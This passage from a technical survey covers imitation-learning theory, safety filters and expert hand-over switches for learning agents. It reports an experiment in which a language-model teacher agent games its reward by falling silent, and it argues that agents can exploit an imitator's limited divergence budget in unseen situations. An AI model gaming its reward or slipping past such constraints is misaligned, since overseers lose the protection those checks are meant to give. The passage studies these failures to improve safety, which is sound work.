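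The own-state bound $uT\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $T$ as long as $u$ stays fixed. Ross and colleagues say $u$ stays fixed when the expert can recover from the agent's mistakes, returning within a few steps of taking over to the states it would normally visit. If the expert can't recover, $u$ may be as large as $T$. The bound then grows with $T^2$ again, and comparing the policies on the agent's own states no longer helps.

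If an accident can happen only once, the total harm never exceeds 1, so the expert-state bound becomes $T\varepsilon$ and the own-state bound becomes $uT\varepsilon$. The only advantage of using the agent's states is then the factor $u$. At 2% disagreement on the dry lip, the expert-state bound is 200% and the own-state bound is 0.2%.

There is an exact formula for the expert's states too. Swapping the two policies in the derivation gives

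$$J(\pi) - J(e) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_e^t}\Big[\sum_a \left[\pi(a \mid s) - e(a \mid s)\right] C_\pi^t(s,a)\Big].$$

Now the recorded states are enough, but the evaluator has to calculate the harm from each departure as if the *agent* acted from then on. For the robot that can't leave the lip, this formula assigns a harm of 9.5% to a drift on the first step. But $C_\pi$ is the agent's own future harm, which the evaluator was trying to find out. Kakade and Langford found the same problem when comparing a learner with the best possible policy, and called it a "measure mismatch". A learner can have little room for improvement at the states it visits and still be far from optimal, because the best policy would visit different states.

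### DAgger

If the errors that matter are those the agent makes in the states it reaches itself, the expert should give answers for those states. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It first trains a policy to imitate recorded runs of the expert. Then the new policy runs, and the expert states what they would have done at each state it reached. The method adds these answers to the dataset, trains the next policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. In the early rounds the expert can choose some of the actions, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never visit.

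After enough rounds (roughly $uT$ of them), at least one of the policies trained along the way satisfies

$$J(\pi) \leq J(e) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states visited in $N$ rounds. The last term is a constant that doesn't grow with the run. For a long task with a small cost at each step it hardly matters. For the probability of a single accident, which can't exceed 1 anyway, a constant of that kind could swallow the whole guarantee, and it takes further rounds to shrink it.

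The expert's answers in DAgger also let us compare the running policy with the expert's on the states the agent visited, without extra labeling. This comparison applies only to that policy, because the retrained one will visit somewhat different states. DAgger also doesn't make training safe. The expert says what they would have done only after the agent has acted, so a robot can still drift and fall while collecting data.

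### A weaker dependence on run length

For more than a decade the usual conclusion was that imitation from recordings suffers a quadratic penalty and DAgger avoids it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* revised this in 2024. Its method of picking the policy under which the expert's recorded actions are most likely is called behaviour cloning with log loss. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and total harm per run is at most $R$, then after $n$ recorded runs

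$$J(\hat\pi) - J(e) \leq \frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies. The run length doesn't appear. If harm can be as much as 1 at every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, without the square.

The proof depends on the chance that the agent departs from the expert *at least once* in a run. The two behave identically until the first departure, so this chance is the same whether the agent or the expert is acting. The evaluator can therefore measure it from the expert's recordings, and the excess harm is at most $R$ times this chance. The robot that drifts from the middle once in a thousand steps departs in 9.5% of 100-step runs, so its excess risk of a fall is at most 9.5%, however badly it behaves on the lip.

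That is hardly better than the old bound of $T\varepsilon$, which is 10%. The improvement is in how fast the agent learns. In the older analysis, the error per step shrinks like $1/n$ and is then multiplied by the number of steps. With log loss, the chance of any departure in the whole run shrinks like $1/n$, so it doesn't have to be multiplied by the number of steps.

For 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs and 95% confidence, the bound on the excess risk of a fall is about 8.5%, whether the corridor has 100 steps or 10,000. Lowering it to 0.2% would take about 42,000 recorded runs. This is a good result for learning theory, but a safety engineer would probably want a method that needs fewer runs.

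The result holds only if one of the candidate policies is the expert's own and the agent applies the same rule throughout the run. If the agent learns a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates grows so fast that the factor of $T$ returns. The factor also generally returns if no candidate matches the expert exactly and the evaluator knows only the error per step. If the expert varies their actions, the error shrinks more slowly, like $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$.

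Under the favourable conditions, asking the expert what to do at the agent's own states brings no general improvement. The paper gives an example with two states and two actions in which every method, interactive or not, has a loss at least proportional to $T/n$, even though a departure never adds more than 1 to the loss. Longer runs didn't make imitation noticeably worse in the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, but they did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complicated expert.

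The argument so far assumes that the agent is trying to copy the expert. A reinforcement learner that departs from the expert on purpose will do so in nearly every run, so the chance of at least one departure is close to 1 and the bound is useless. The weighted sum over the agent's own states still works, because a harmless improvement adds nothing to it.

### Continuous actions

The 2024 argument also works only if the agent matches the expert exactly most of the time. An agent controlling a steering wheel or a motor never matches exactly, so it deviates from the expert in every run. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with run length. If an error of 0.01 millimetres grows by 10% at each step, it reaches nearly 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

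The result is surprising because it holds even in stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies away both when nobody steers and when the expert does. The proof considers two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would imitate the expert poorly, while any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well risks destabilising the system it is in. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control began with larger errors than the learned policies but ended up closer to the expert's path than every one tested.

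More elaborate policies can avoid this result. In *action chunking*, for example, the policy commits to several actions at a time without looking at the state in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that a policy that still decides at every step, but from an older state, reduces error by exactly as much as chunking does. This casts doubt on the explanation that chunking helps because fewer decisions leave fewer chances for error.

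If the system isn't stable by itself, chunking may not help, and Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method can always avoid exponential error using ordinary recordings of the expert. Zhang and colleagues instead add random noise to the expert's actions as the expert performs them, so that the recordings show how the expert gets back on course. This removes the exponential growth without querying the expert again. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies performed so badly that they collected poor data. But adding noise to the expert's steps is itself risky when the expert is walking near a real drop.

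Stability has the same role here as recoverability has in the bound of Ross and colleagues. Both concern whether the expert would bring things back to normal from where the agent has ended up.

### When it helps to ask at the agent's own states

Robotics researchers have kept finding that interactive methods beat plain imitation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, still warns that a robot with low imitation error can fail once it acts on its own. Several recent results explain how these findings fit with the 2024 theory.

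One explanation is that researchers count the expert's work in different units. The 2024 paper counts whole runs, in which the expert labels every step. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts single answers. Its variant of DAgger runs the agent, picks one state at random from the run and asks only about that state. The excess harm after $N$ answers is at most about $uT\ln|\Pi|/N$. With the same budget, the bound for cloning from recordings is $RT\ln|\Pi|/(cN)$, where one answer uses as much of the budget as $c$ recorded steps. Asking therefore has the better guarantee when $c$ is well below $R/u$. On the dry lip, if drifting is the only possible mistake, $R/u$ is 1,000, so asking would be worthwhile even if each answer used as much of the budget as a hundred recorded steps. In tests on four simulated robots, the method matched or beat cloning on several tasks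 with half as many labels, though the gain was smaller on the easier tasks.

Another explanation is that the agent may be unable to represent the expert's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, starting from the performance difference identity. An expert may choose between equally good actions for complicated and irrelevant reasons. Copying those choices takes a large model, while the value of each action, the counterpart of $C_e$ for rewards, can be simple. Viano and colleagues' method only has to represent the values, provided it can query the expert along its own runs. They also proved that recordings alone don't make this possible in general. In their experiments, the method had its largest advantage when the agent's neural network was much smaller than the expert's.

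Experts also make slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who usually acts well but takes a wrong action with probability $\eta$ at each step. The agent has to do as well as the expert would without the slips. If it learns from recordings, the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with run length. An expert who slips on 5% of steps completes 100 steps without a slip in only about one run in 170, and in the other runs, the recording after the first slip may show states that a faultless expert would never have reached. If the agent instead queries the same expert at the states it reaches itself, a slip makes one answer wrong but doesn't affect the rest of the run. The number of runs needed then grows at most with the square of the run length, assuming the agent knows how often the expert slips and what the slips look like. If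 it doesn't know, the guarantee requires that the expert always intends the same action in a given state and doesn't slip too often.

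## Estimating what the expert would do when it cannot be asked

Comparing an agent with an expert at the agent's own states requires an expert who can answer at each one. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a driving agent in a simulator that takes 30 control decisions a second. At that rate, an hour of driving requires 108,000 answers. They also point out that people need feedback to drive well, so a person's answers get worse when their steering has no effect on the car. Their own expert was a program that read the positions of other cars directly from the simulator, which it couldn't do on a real road with only a camera.

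Evaluators therefore often replace the expert's policy $e$ with an estimate $\hat e$, fitted to answers the expert gave earlier. For total variation, the error this adds at any one state has a simple limit:

$$\left|\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\hat e) - \mathrm{TV}(\pi,e)\right| \leq \mathrm{TV}(\hat e, e).$$

If the estimate is within 0.01 of the expert at some state, the comparison there is off by at most 0.01. KL divergence has no such limit. But the data come mostly from states the expert reached, so the estimate can be much worse elsewhere. In the first corridor, an estimate that is always right in the middle and always wrong on the lip is 99.9% accurate on the expert's recordings, but wrong at nearly every step of a robot that drifts the whole way.

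### Predicting disagreement

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, skips the expert's action and predicts only whether the agent would disagree with it. The agent is a neural network that turns a camera image into a steering angle and a decision to brake or not. A second, smaller network takes the first one's internal representation of the image and outputs the probability that the agent's steering is close enough to the expert's. Its training labels come from images for which the expert's steering is on record. An image counts as safe if

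$$(a_\pi - a_e)^2 \leq 0.0025,$$

so the two angles may differ by 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the small network predicts a larger difference, the expert drives.

Zhang and Cho picked this threshold so that about a fifth of the initial training images would count as unsafe. It has no connection with harm, since a difference of 0.05 may be trivial on an empty straight road but disastrous beside a lorry. The label also ignores the brake, so an agent that steers as the expert would but hits a slower car without braking is labelled safe at every step.

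The classifier still worked well in the simulator. An agent trained only on the expert's recordings drove poorly alone, but it drove perfectly on three test tracks when the classifier could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of retraining on the images the classifier had flagged, the agent drove perfectly by itself. The classifier seemed to react mostly to other cars and sharp bends, and recognising such difficult situations is presumably easier to learn than driving.

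Asking the expert only about flagged images saves a lot of labelling, but a departure that the classifier misses never gets a label, so the next round of training can't use it. When departures are rare, most flags can also be false. Suppose the corridor robot departs from the expert on 2% of its steps, and a classifier catches 95% of those departures while raising a false alarm on 5% of the other steps. It flags 6.8% of all steps, and fewer than three in ten of those flags are real departures. An evaluator who knows both error rates can calculate the true 2% from the 6.8%. But those rates come from states where the expert has answered, and they may be quite different on the lip.

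Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argued that a single threshold on disagreement with the expert is too strict far from danger and too loose near it. They added a second signal, *doubt*, which is the variance of the actions chosen by a group of networks trained on the same examples. The networks, which together make up the agent, choose similar actions where examples are plentiful and more varied actions further away. The agent may act only if doubt is below one threshold and the networks' average action is within another threshold of the expert's. The second test requires the expert's actual action, but an evaluator can measure doubt when the expert is absent.

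They compared the two tests separately on a simulated pendulum that the agent had to bring upright. With thresholds fixed in advance, the doubt test never let the agent carry the pendulum out of the region from which the expert could recover, in 30 repetitions of six rounds each. The disagreement test did, at both thresholds they tried, even though it had the expert's true action at every step. It failed because the agent can agree with the expert by chance. A badly fitted curve still crosses the correct one in places, some of them dangerous, and agreement there does not mean that the agent will agree with the expert one step later. So an exact comparison at one state can be a worse safeguard than a rough measure of how familiar the state is.

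On a simulated running robot, the doubt test again gave the better trade-off. The agent learned more for the same loss in the joint performance of agent and expert. However, performance meant distance covered, and the task did not define an unsafe state.

Disagreement among the networks is a useful measure of danger only if the expert avoids dangerous states. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that it fails where the expert often has to pass close to a hazard. If the only way to the goal runs along the edge of a drop, the recordings contain many steps there, so the networks agree, and the doubt test alone would permit any step, however far from the expert's. Menda and colleagues therefore also keep the test that limits how far the learner's action can be from the expert's. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a recent successor, uses the same two tests as its baseline and has the expert supply an action at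 every step.

### Distance from recorded behaviour

An evaluator can also leave the agent's action aside and measure how far the agent has strayed from the recordings. García and Fernández store states $s_j$ together with the action to take there, and define the risk of a new state as

$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j \lVert s - s_j \rVert < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

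A risk of 1 marks an *unfamiliar state*, one unlike any in which the expert's behaviour has been recorded. The expert acts in unfamiliar states, and in all others the agent copies the action stored with the nearest state, adding a little random noise so that it can discover improvements.

The threshold $\theta$ is the average distance between consecutive states in an expert's run. This is a sensible scale, but it is measured along the direction of travel and applied in every direction. If the corridor robot advances 50 centimetres per step and the lip is 40 centimetres from the middle, the whole lip and a point 5 centimetres past the edge can both count as familiar to an expert who never went there.

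The choice of states to store matters too. In a helicopter simulator, García and Fernández stored every step of 100 expert runs, 600,000 cases in all, and an agent that copied the action from the nearest case kept crashing. Their own method lets the agent act from the start and, only when it reaches an unfamiliar state, stores that state with the expert's action. In a pole-balancing task, an agent using this method scored 9,230, close to the expert's 9,292. An agent that used only stored expert runs scored 8,055 and failed in most runs. This fits the reasoning behind DAgger.

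Their car-parking task shows how much safety the risk function provides once the agent starts to explore. Exploratory noise with a standard deviation of 0.0009 caused no collisions and improved the parking slightly. A hundred times as much noise gave the best parking, but with about 79 collisions in 500 attempts. Tripling the random error in the steering, with the exploratory noise off, caused repeated collisions. The stored states had been safe for a car that steered fairly accurately, and the risk function does not account for where the next step might lead.

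The store also becomes less representative of the expert, because actions that turn out better replace the expert's. In the parking task, a shorter route around one side of the obstacle eventually replaced the expert's route around the other. From then on, a low risk meant only that the agent was close to its own past successes.

Comparing single states also ignores how the agent got there. A filter can instead compare the agent's path so far with two sets of recordings, one of safe runs and one of runs that ended in an accident. Because runs differ in pace, such a filter can use *dynamic time warping*, which stretches two sequences until they line up as well as possible and adds up the differences that remain. For a path $x_1,\dots,x_i$ and a recording $y_1,\dots,y_j$, the cost is

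$$W(i,j) = \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert + \min\{W(i-1,j),\; W(i,j-1),\; W(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

A robot that pauses at every point of the expert's route has a distance of zero from the expert's run. After each step, the filter computes the path's distance from both sets and stops the run if the path is closer to the accidents.

The accident recordings make the filter more tolerant of harmless new paths, which may be far from the safe runs but even farther from the accidents. However, someone has to supply recordings of accidents, which in the corridor are falls. The filter also classifies a path when it resembles neither set of recordings. If the recordings contain only positions, the stretching removes differences in speed, so the filter can miss a path that is dangerous because of its speed. A low crash count doesn't prove that such a filter is useful, because a filter that ends every run after two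 steps will prevent almost all crashes but also almost all learning.

### Failure detectors for robots

Recent detectors that monitor robots as they work use similar ideas. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the detector scores the last few observations and actions by how far they deviate from normal execution and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs.

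An unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily unsafe. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a difference in what the robot observes need not lead to failure, and that estimating a model's uncertainty directly can take a lot of computation. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore raise an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are uncertain, both at the same time.

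A pair of networks detects unfamiliar observations. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network's error is small on observations similar to those and larger on unfamiliar ones.

To detect uncertain actions, Römer and colleagues sample many action sequences from the robot's policy and measure how scattered they are. They use entropy, which measures how many different actions the policy is spread over. Menda and colleagues used variance, which is misleading when there are several good ways to act. For example, a racing driver who steers 30 degrees left or right equally often always clears the obstacle, but has a variance of 900. A driver whose steering is spread evenly between those extremes often hits it, but has a variance of only 300. With angles grouped into 10-degree bins, the entropy is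 0.69 nats for the first driver and 1.79 for the second, so the driver who often hits the obstacle correctly gets the higher score.

Both scores are sums over a short time window. Conformal prediction sets the thresholds, using a set of successful runs to keep the probability of a false alarm in a new successful run below a chosen level. In five simulated and real environments, this detector was more accurate than existing ones and gave earlier warnings. Its guarantee doesn't limit how many failures it misses, because the calibration uses only successful runs. Requiring both signs can only add to the misses, and the detector won't catch a robot that is confident and wrong.

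*ActProbe* (2026) requires only the robot's action sequences, which it converts into a probability of failure at each step. On unseen tasks, its early warnings scored 9.0% higher than other detectors' in ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random failing run above a random successful one. ROC-AUC averages over every possible threshold, but whoever installs the detector has to choose one, and needs to know what share of failures it catches in time at that threshold and how often it stops a run that would have succeeded.

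These detectors also use a different standard from an expert comparison. Römer and colleagues calibrate on the robot's own successful runs and count a run as failed if the robot doesn't complete its task. By that standard, a run in which the robot drifts along the lip for 100 steps and arrives on time is normal. If the robot's policy is still changing, what counts as normal changes too, and the thresholds need recalibrating.

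### Imitating the expert

The most direct substitute for the expert is an imitator, a model trained on recordings to predict the probability of each action the expert might take. These probabilities, unlike a distance to the recordings, can be used directly in any formula for comparing two policies.

Fiorino (2026), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering*, used a model of this kind to restrict a learning agent. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained only on safe runs. The agent may take an action only if the model assigns that action a probability above a threshold. The first test used a grid of 25 cells with two fixed traps and one that moves every three steps. After the model was trained on 325 safe runs, an agent choosing at random among the permitted actions entered no traps in 798,051 test steps.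 A learner under the same restriction found the shortest route, eight steps, without entering a trap, while a learner that had only the recorded runs needed 17 steps. In a much noisier simulation of type 1 diabetes, where the actions are insulin doses, blood glucose left the safe range on 28,501 of 3.61 million test steps, or 0.8%.

The threshold is flawed because some action always passes it, even in a state where every action is dangerous. The model's probabilities for the five moves in the grid add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more, which is above the threshold of 0.15. With 15 insulin doses, at least one has a probability of about 0.067 or more, which is above the threshold of 0.05. Fiorino reports that the filter never ran out of permitted actions and suggests that it might in more complex environments, but it can't if the threshold is below 1 divided by the number of actions.

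The filter can also be too strict. If no recording includes a cell, the model treats that cell as unsafe at all times, and the agent can't find a route through it. A careful expert can avoid this in a small grid by visiting as many safe cells as possible, but nobody can do the same in a world where new situations keep turning up.

### What an imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues argue that in new situations even an ideal imitator is a poor substitute for the expert. Their Bayesian imitator starts with many hypotheses about how the expert acts, giving simpler ones more weight. It then adjusts the weights to fit the recordings and predicts with the weighted average.

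Suppose a red light in the corridor has never come on. Every recording then fits both the hypothesis "always walks forward" and the hypothesis "walks forward until the red light comes on, then steps off". If the second takes 10 more bits to describe, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the first, and no recording made without the light can change that ratio. The real expert would never step off, but the recordings can't establish this, so the imitator has to give stepping off some probability. An agent whose flawed reward is higher for stepping off can then wait for the light and do it, with a divergence of about 10 bits, or 7 nats, from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the expert.

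The theorem makes this general. Let $U$ be the agent's objective, $E$ any event that has not happened before, and $K(\cdot)$ the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Once $E$ happens, for any score $v$ below the best achievable there is a policy $\pi$ that scores more than $v$ and whose total divergence from the imitator $\xi$, over the rest of the agent's life, is at most about

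$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d \ \text{ bits}.$$

The third term is the length of a number that the search for $\pi$ needs as an input, and $d$ is a small constant. To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues pair every hypothesis about the expert with a twin that behaves the same way until $E$ and then follows $\pi$. The twin's program is longer only by the amount in the formula. Until $E$ happens, both hypotheses fit the recordings equally well, so the twins keep a fixed share of the weight.

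The bound depends on neither the expert's real behaviour after $E$ nor the length of the run. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of these events falls extraordinarily slowly. If the best-scoring policies are the dangerous ones, a limit on divergence from the imitator must be very tight to exclude them.

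They looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was an automatic rating of how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral generated the student's replies and also served as the model of how a teacher talks. They limited the agent's divergence from that model over a whole conversation to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

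The agent, playing the teacher, learned to stop talking. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the rater gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, which the agent could collect repeatedly. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used a good part of it at the start to establish the silence. After that it used almost none, because the model predicts more silence once a conversation has gone quiet. With 10 nats it established the silence only some of the time. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the ordinary Mixtral teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

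A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to do with certainty something that has a one in 22,000 chance under the model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of real teachers than from that of the model.

Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though their average divergence per token was lower. An evaluator who tracked that average would have recorded an improvement, so the total divergence over the run is a safer measure.

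The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator, the harm was mild, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high score. But the experiment shows an agent using a small allowance to move an imitator into behaviour the people it imitates would rarely show.

### A more cautious imitator

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to take the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis gives to an action. Rank the hypotheses by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. The cautious imitator is then

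$$\hat e_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{kept}} \nu(a \mid h).$$

If the true description of the expert is among those kept, $\hat e_\alpha$ never gives an action more probability than the expert does. The agent therefore diverges from $\hat e_\alpha$ at least as much as it diverges from the expert, so any upper limit on its divergence from $\hat e_\alpha$ also applies to its divergence from the expert. In the corridor, "always walks forward" gives stepping off a probability of zero, so the minimum is also zero, whether or not the light is on.

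For the agent to keep the true description throughout with probability $1-\delta$, $\alpha$ must be smaller than $\delta$ times that description's initial weight. If describing the expert takes 100 bits, that weight is around $10^{-30}$. The agent must then take an enormous number of hypotheses seriously, including many strange ones. Wherever they disagree, some probability is left over, and the agent asks for help with that probability. These requests become rarer as it learns, but they require an expert who can answer. With nobody to ask, the agent has to do something else, such as stop, which is fine for the corridor robot but not for a car on a motorway.

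Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator yet. A group of trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. There is no such argument for networks that all learned from the same recordings, like those in EnsembleDAgger. They could all have learned to walk forward without any of them representing what might happen under a red light.

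One objection is that rewards are no easier to extrapolate than behaviour. If the evaluator replaces the imitator with a better reward or a longer list of harms, someone still has to work out what those imply when the red light comes on, and they were written or learned without it. This is a good reason not to expect a reward to substitute for the imitator, but it doesn't make the ordinary imitator any safer. The limit on divergence was supposed to protect against a flawed reward, yet the imitator is least able to rule out highly rewarded actions in new situations, where the reward is most likely to be wrong.

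## Handing control to the expert when the agent departs from it

An evaluator who can compare the agent's next action with the expert's policy before the agent takes it can also block it. At each step the agent proposes an action, and a program called the *switch* scores it. If the score is acceptable, the agent takes the action; otherwise the expert acts instead (a *hand-over*). SafeDAgger's classifier is one kind of switch, and later methods differ mainly in what they score.

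During training, the environment therefore responds to a mixture of two policies. If $F(s)$ is the probability that the agent proposes an action the switch rejects in state $s$, the mixture is

$$b(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ accepted}] + e(a \mid s)\,F(s).$$

A hand-over also produces training data, which records what the expert does in a state the agent reached and labels the agent's proposed action as a mistake.

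This section again uses the careful corridor expert, who drifts about once in 1,000 steps and falls about once in 5,000 runs.

### Rejecting actions the expert would rarely take

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* introduced EGPO, which hands control to the expert when the agent chooses an action to which the expert gives a probability below $\eta$. In the states where the expert took over, the agent raises its estimate of the value of the expert's action and lowers its estimate for its own alternatives. EGPO also penalizes the agent, adjusting the penalty during training to keep hand-overs below 20 per run.

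The paper's theorem limits the failures that happen during training. Let $\varepsilon$ be the expert's highest chance, in any state, of causing a failure with the next action. Let $K_\eta$ be the largest number of actions that pass the test in any one state. A discount factor $\gamma$ gives a failure $t$ steps ahead a weight of $\gamma^t$. The expected discounted number of failures under the mixture is then at most

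$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\right).$$

The proof starts from the performance difference identity. Steps on which the expert acts add nothing to its sum, so only the agent's accepted actions matter. The expert takes each accepted action with probability at least $\eta$, so if one were very dangerous, the expert would often fail too. The failure chances of the accepted actions therefore add up to at most $\varepsilon/\eta$. The last term covers actions that do no immediate harm but leave the robot somewhere the expert might fail later.

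In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of 1% accepts only the forward action and gives a bound of 4%, although the true figure can't exceed the expert's own 0.02%. A threshold of 0.05% also accepts drifting and raises the bound to 44%, while a robot that always drifts scores about 9% on the same discounted measure. The theorem correctly shows that a stricter threshold and a safer expert both help, but its bound is far too high to use as a risk estimate.

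Its assumptions are also demanding. The expert's failure rate has to be low in *every* state, including states that only a poor agent would reach. The proof also assumes that the agent's probability for any action is at most 1. That is true for a discrete set of actions, but a continuous steering angle has a probability density, which can be higher than 1. For example, a policy that steers with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4. The driving experiments used continuous steering and acceleration, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

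In those experiments the expert was a program, and the agent trained on 100 simulated road layouts for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. It then drove alone on 50 new layouts. Each collision added 1 to the cost.

| Driver on the new layouts | Runs completed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO agent, alone | 85% | 0.56 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| Imitation from recordings | 57% | 0.13 |
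| Reinforcement learning with a cost limit (SAC-Lagrangian) | 65% | 2.21 |

The EGPO agent completed almost as many runs as its expert, with less than half the safety cost. An agent trained to imitate recordings had an even lower cost, but it averaged 15 km/h against the EGPO agent's 27.5 and often failed to arrive. During training, the cost under joint control stayed close to zero. Replacing the expert with programs that completed only 60% or 30% of runs raised the training cost and produced worse agents.

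In a small trial on a single map, a person acted as the expert. The agent reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps, with a total training cost of 6. SAC-Lagrangian took 185,000 steps to reach a similar rate, with a total cost of 452. Its cost per step was about six times as high, so much of the gap in total cost came from its longer training.

### Rejecting actions that add danger

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, score an action by how much danger it adds. Their method, SAILR, hands over when

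$$C_e(s,a) - \sum_{a'} e(a' \mid s)\,C_e(s,a') > \kappa,$$

where $C_e$ is the discounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the expert acts after this step. The left side is the cost of a departure for a single action. In practice SAILR has to use an estimate $\hat C_e$, and $\sigma$ measures how far that estimate can understate the danger from one step to the next. Wagener and colleagues prove that the probability of failure under joint control is at most

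$$\hat C_e(\text{start}) + \frac{\kappa + \sigma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the estimated risk if the expert acts from the start of the run. The second follows from the performance difference identity, because each accepted action adds at most $\kappa$ (plus any error) and the discount weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For this theorem, the expert only has to be safe from the starting state, because a move into a state the expert can't handle counts as added danger. EGPO's theorem requires an expert who is safe everywhere.

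Small additions to the risk still accumulate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a perfect estimate, keeping the total added risk below 1% requires a threshold $\kappa$ of 0.0001, a tenth of the risk of one drift. Even a threshold of 0.002 would accept a drift at every step, because one drift adds a risk of only 0.001.

Measuring danger relative to the expert also means that the agent keeps control in states where the expert can no longer prevent a failure, because nothing the agent does there adds much risk. Wagener and colleagues regard this as an advantage over switches that use total risk, which would keep the expert in charge even when it can't help. But it means an evaluator can't take the absence of hand-overs as a sign that the agent is in a safe position.

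A hand-over ends the agent's run with a penalty, so a well-trained agent should avoid hand-overs and stay safe after the switch is removed. This works only if every state has at least one action that does not trigger the switch. Otherwise the agent may collect reward on the way to a dead end and accept the penalty there. SAILR's rule always meets this condition, because the least dangerous action in a state is never more dangerous than the expert's actions are on average. However, performance can suffer, because the agent may never learn the best policy if that policy would sometimes trigger the switch.

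The experiments show why the condition matters. In one task, a simulated two-legged runner called a half-cheetah had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. With a simple switch that predicted the height one step ahead, the agent had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe once it ran alone. Wagener and colleagues suspect that by the time this switch detected a problem, no acceptable action was left. Agents trained with a switch that planned 16 steps ahead were safe alone. All versions of SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than three methods based on cost limits.

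In a second task, a simple robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle that extended beyond the permitted area. The expert just braked to a stop. When the switch used a model with half the robot's true mass and counted only exits from the area as harm, violations kept accumulating during training. There were far fewer violations when the switch used the same wrong model with a measure of harm that rose gradually near the boundary. A gradual measure gives earlier warning, so an error in the model matters less.

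### Letting a better agent through

Both of these switches treat the expert as the standard of good behaviour. Xue and colleagues wanted to train agents with mediocre experts, so they switch control using their value-based test, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the largest loss of expected return allowed. They prove that the return under joint control is at least the expert's minus $\varepsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$, and the expert's return does not limit how high it can go. Their driving experiments used a threshold of 1.2 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the guarantee allows a loss of 120 points. This is a weak guarantee, since EGPO's expert collected about 390 points per run, undiscounted, in the same simulator.

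The experiments are better evidence. With middling and poor experts, agents trained by EGPO did about as well as their experts, while agents trained with the value-based switch did much better. EGPO also did badly with an expert whose actions varied little. Such an expert gives a low probability to almost anything the agent might do, so a likelihood switch rejects nearly everything, even actions as good as the expert's.

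To estimate values, Xue and colleagues first let the expert drive for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions, then train ten networks on the results. The switch also gives the expert control when the networks' estimates of the value of the agent's action differ too much. Like EnsembleDAgger's doubt test, this helps in unfamiliar states unless all the networks fail to detect the same danger.

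### The switches in the corridor

Suppose the robot can also *jog*, which takes it two steps ahead along the middle at no risk. The expert jogs only once in 10,000 steps. A robot that jogged all the way would finish in half the time, so training should encourage this kind of departure from the expert's policy.

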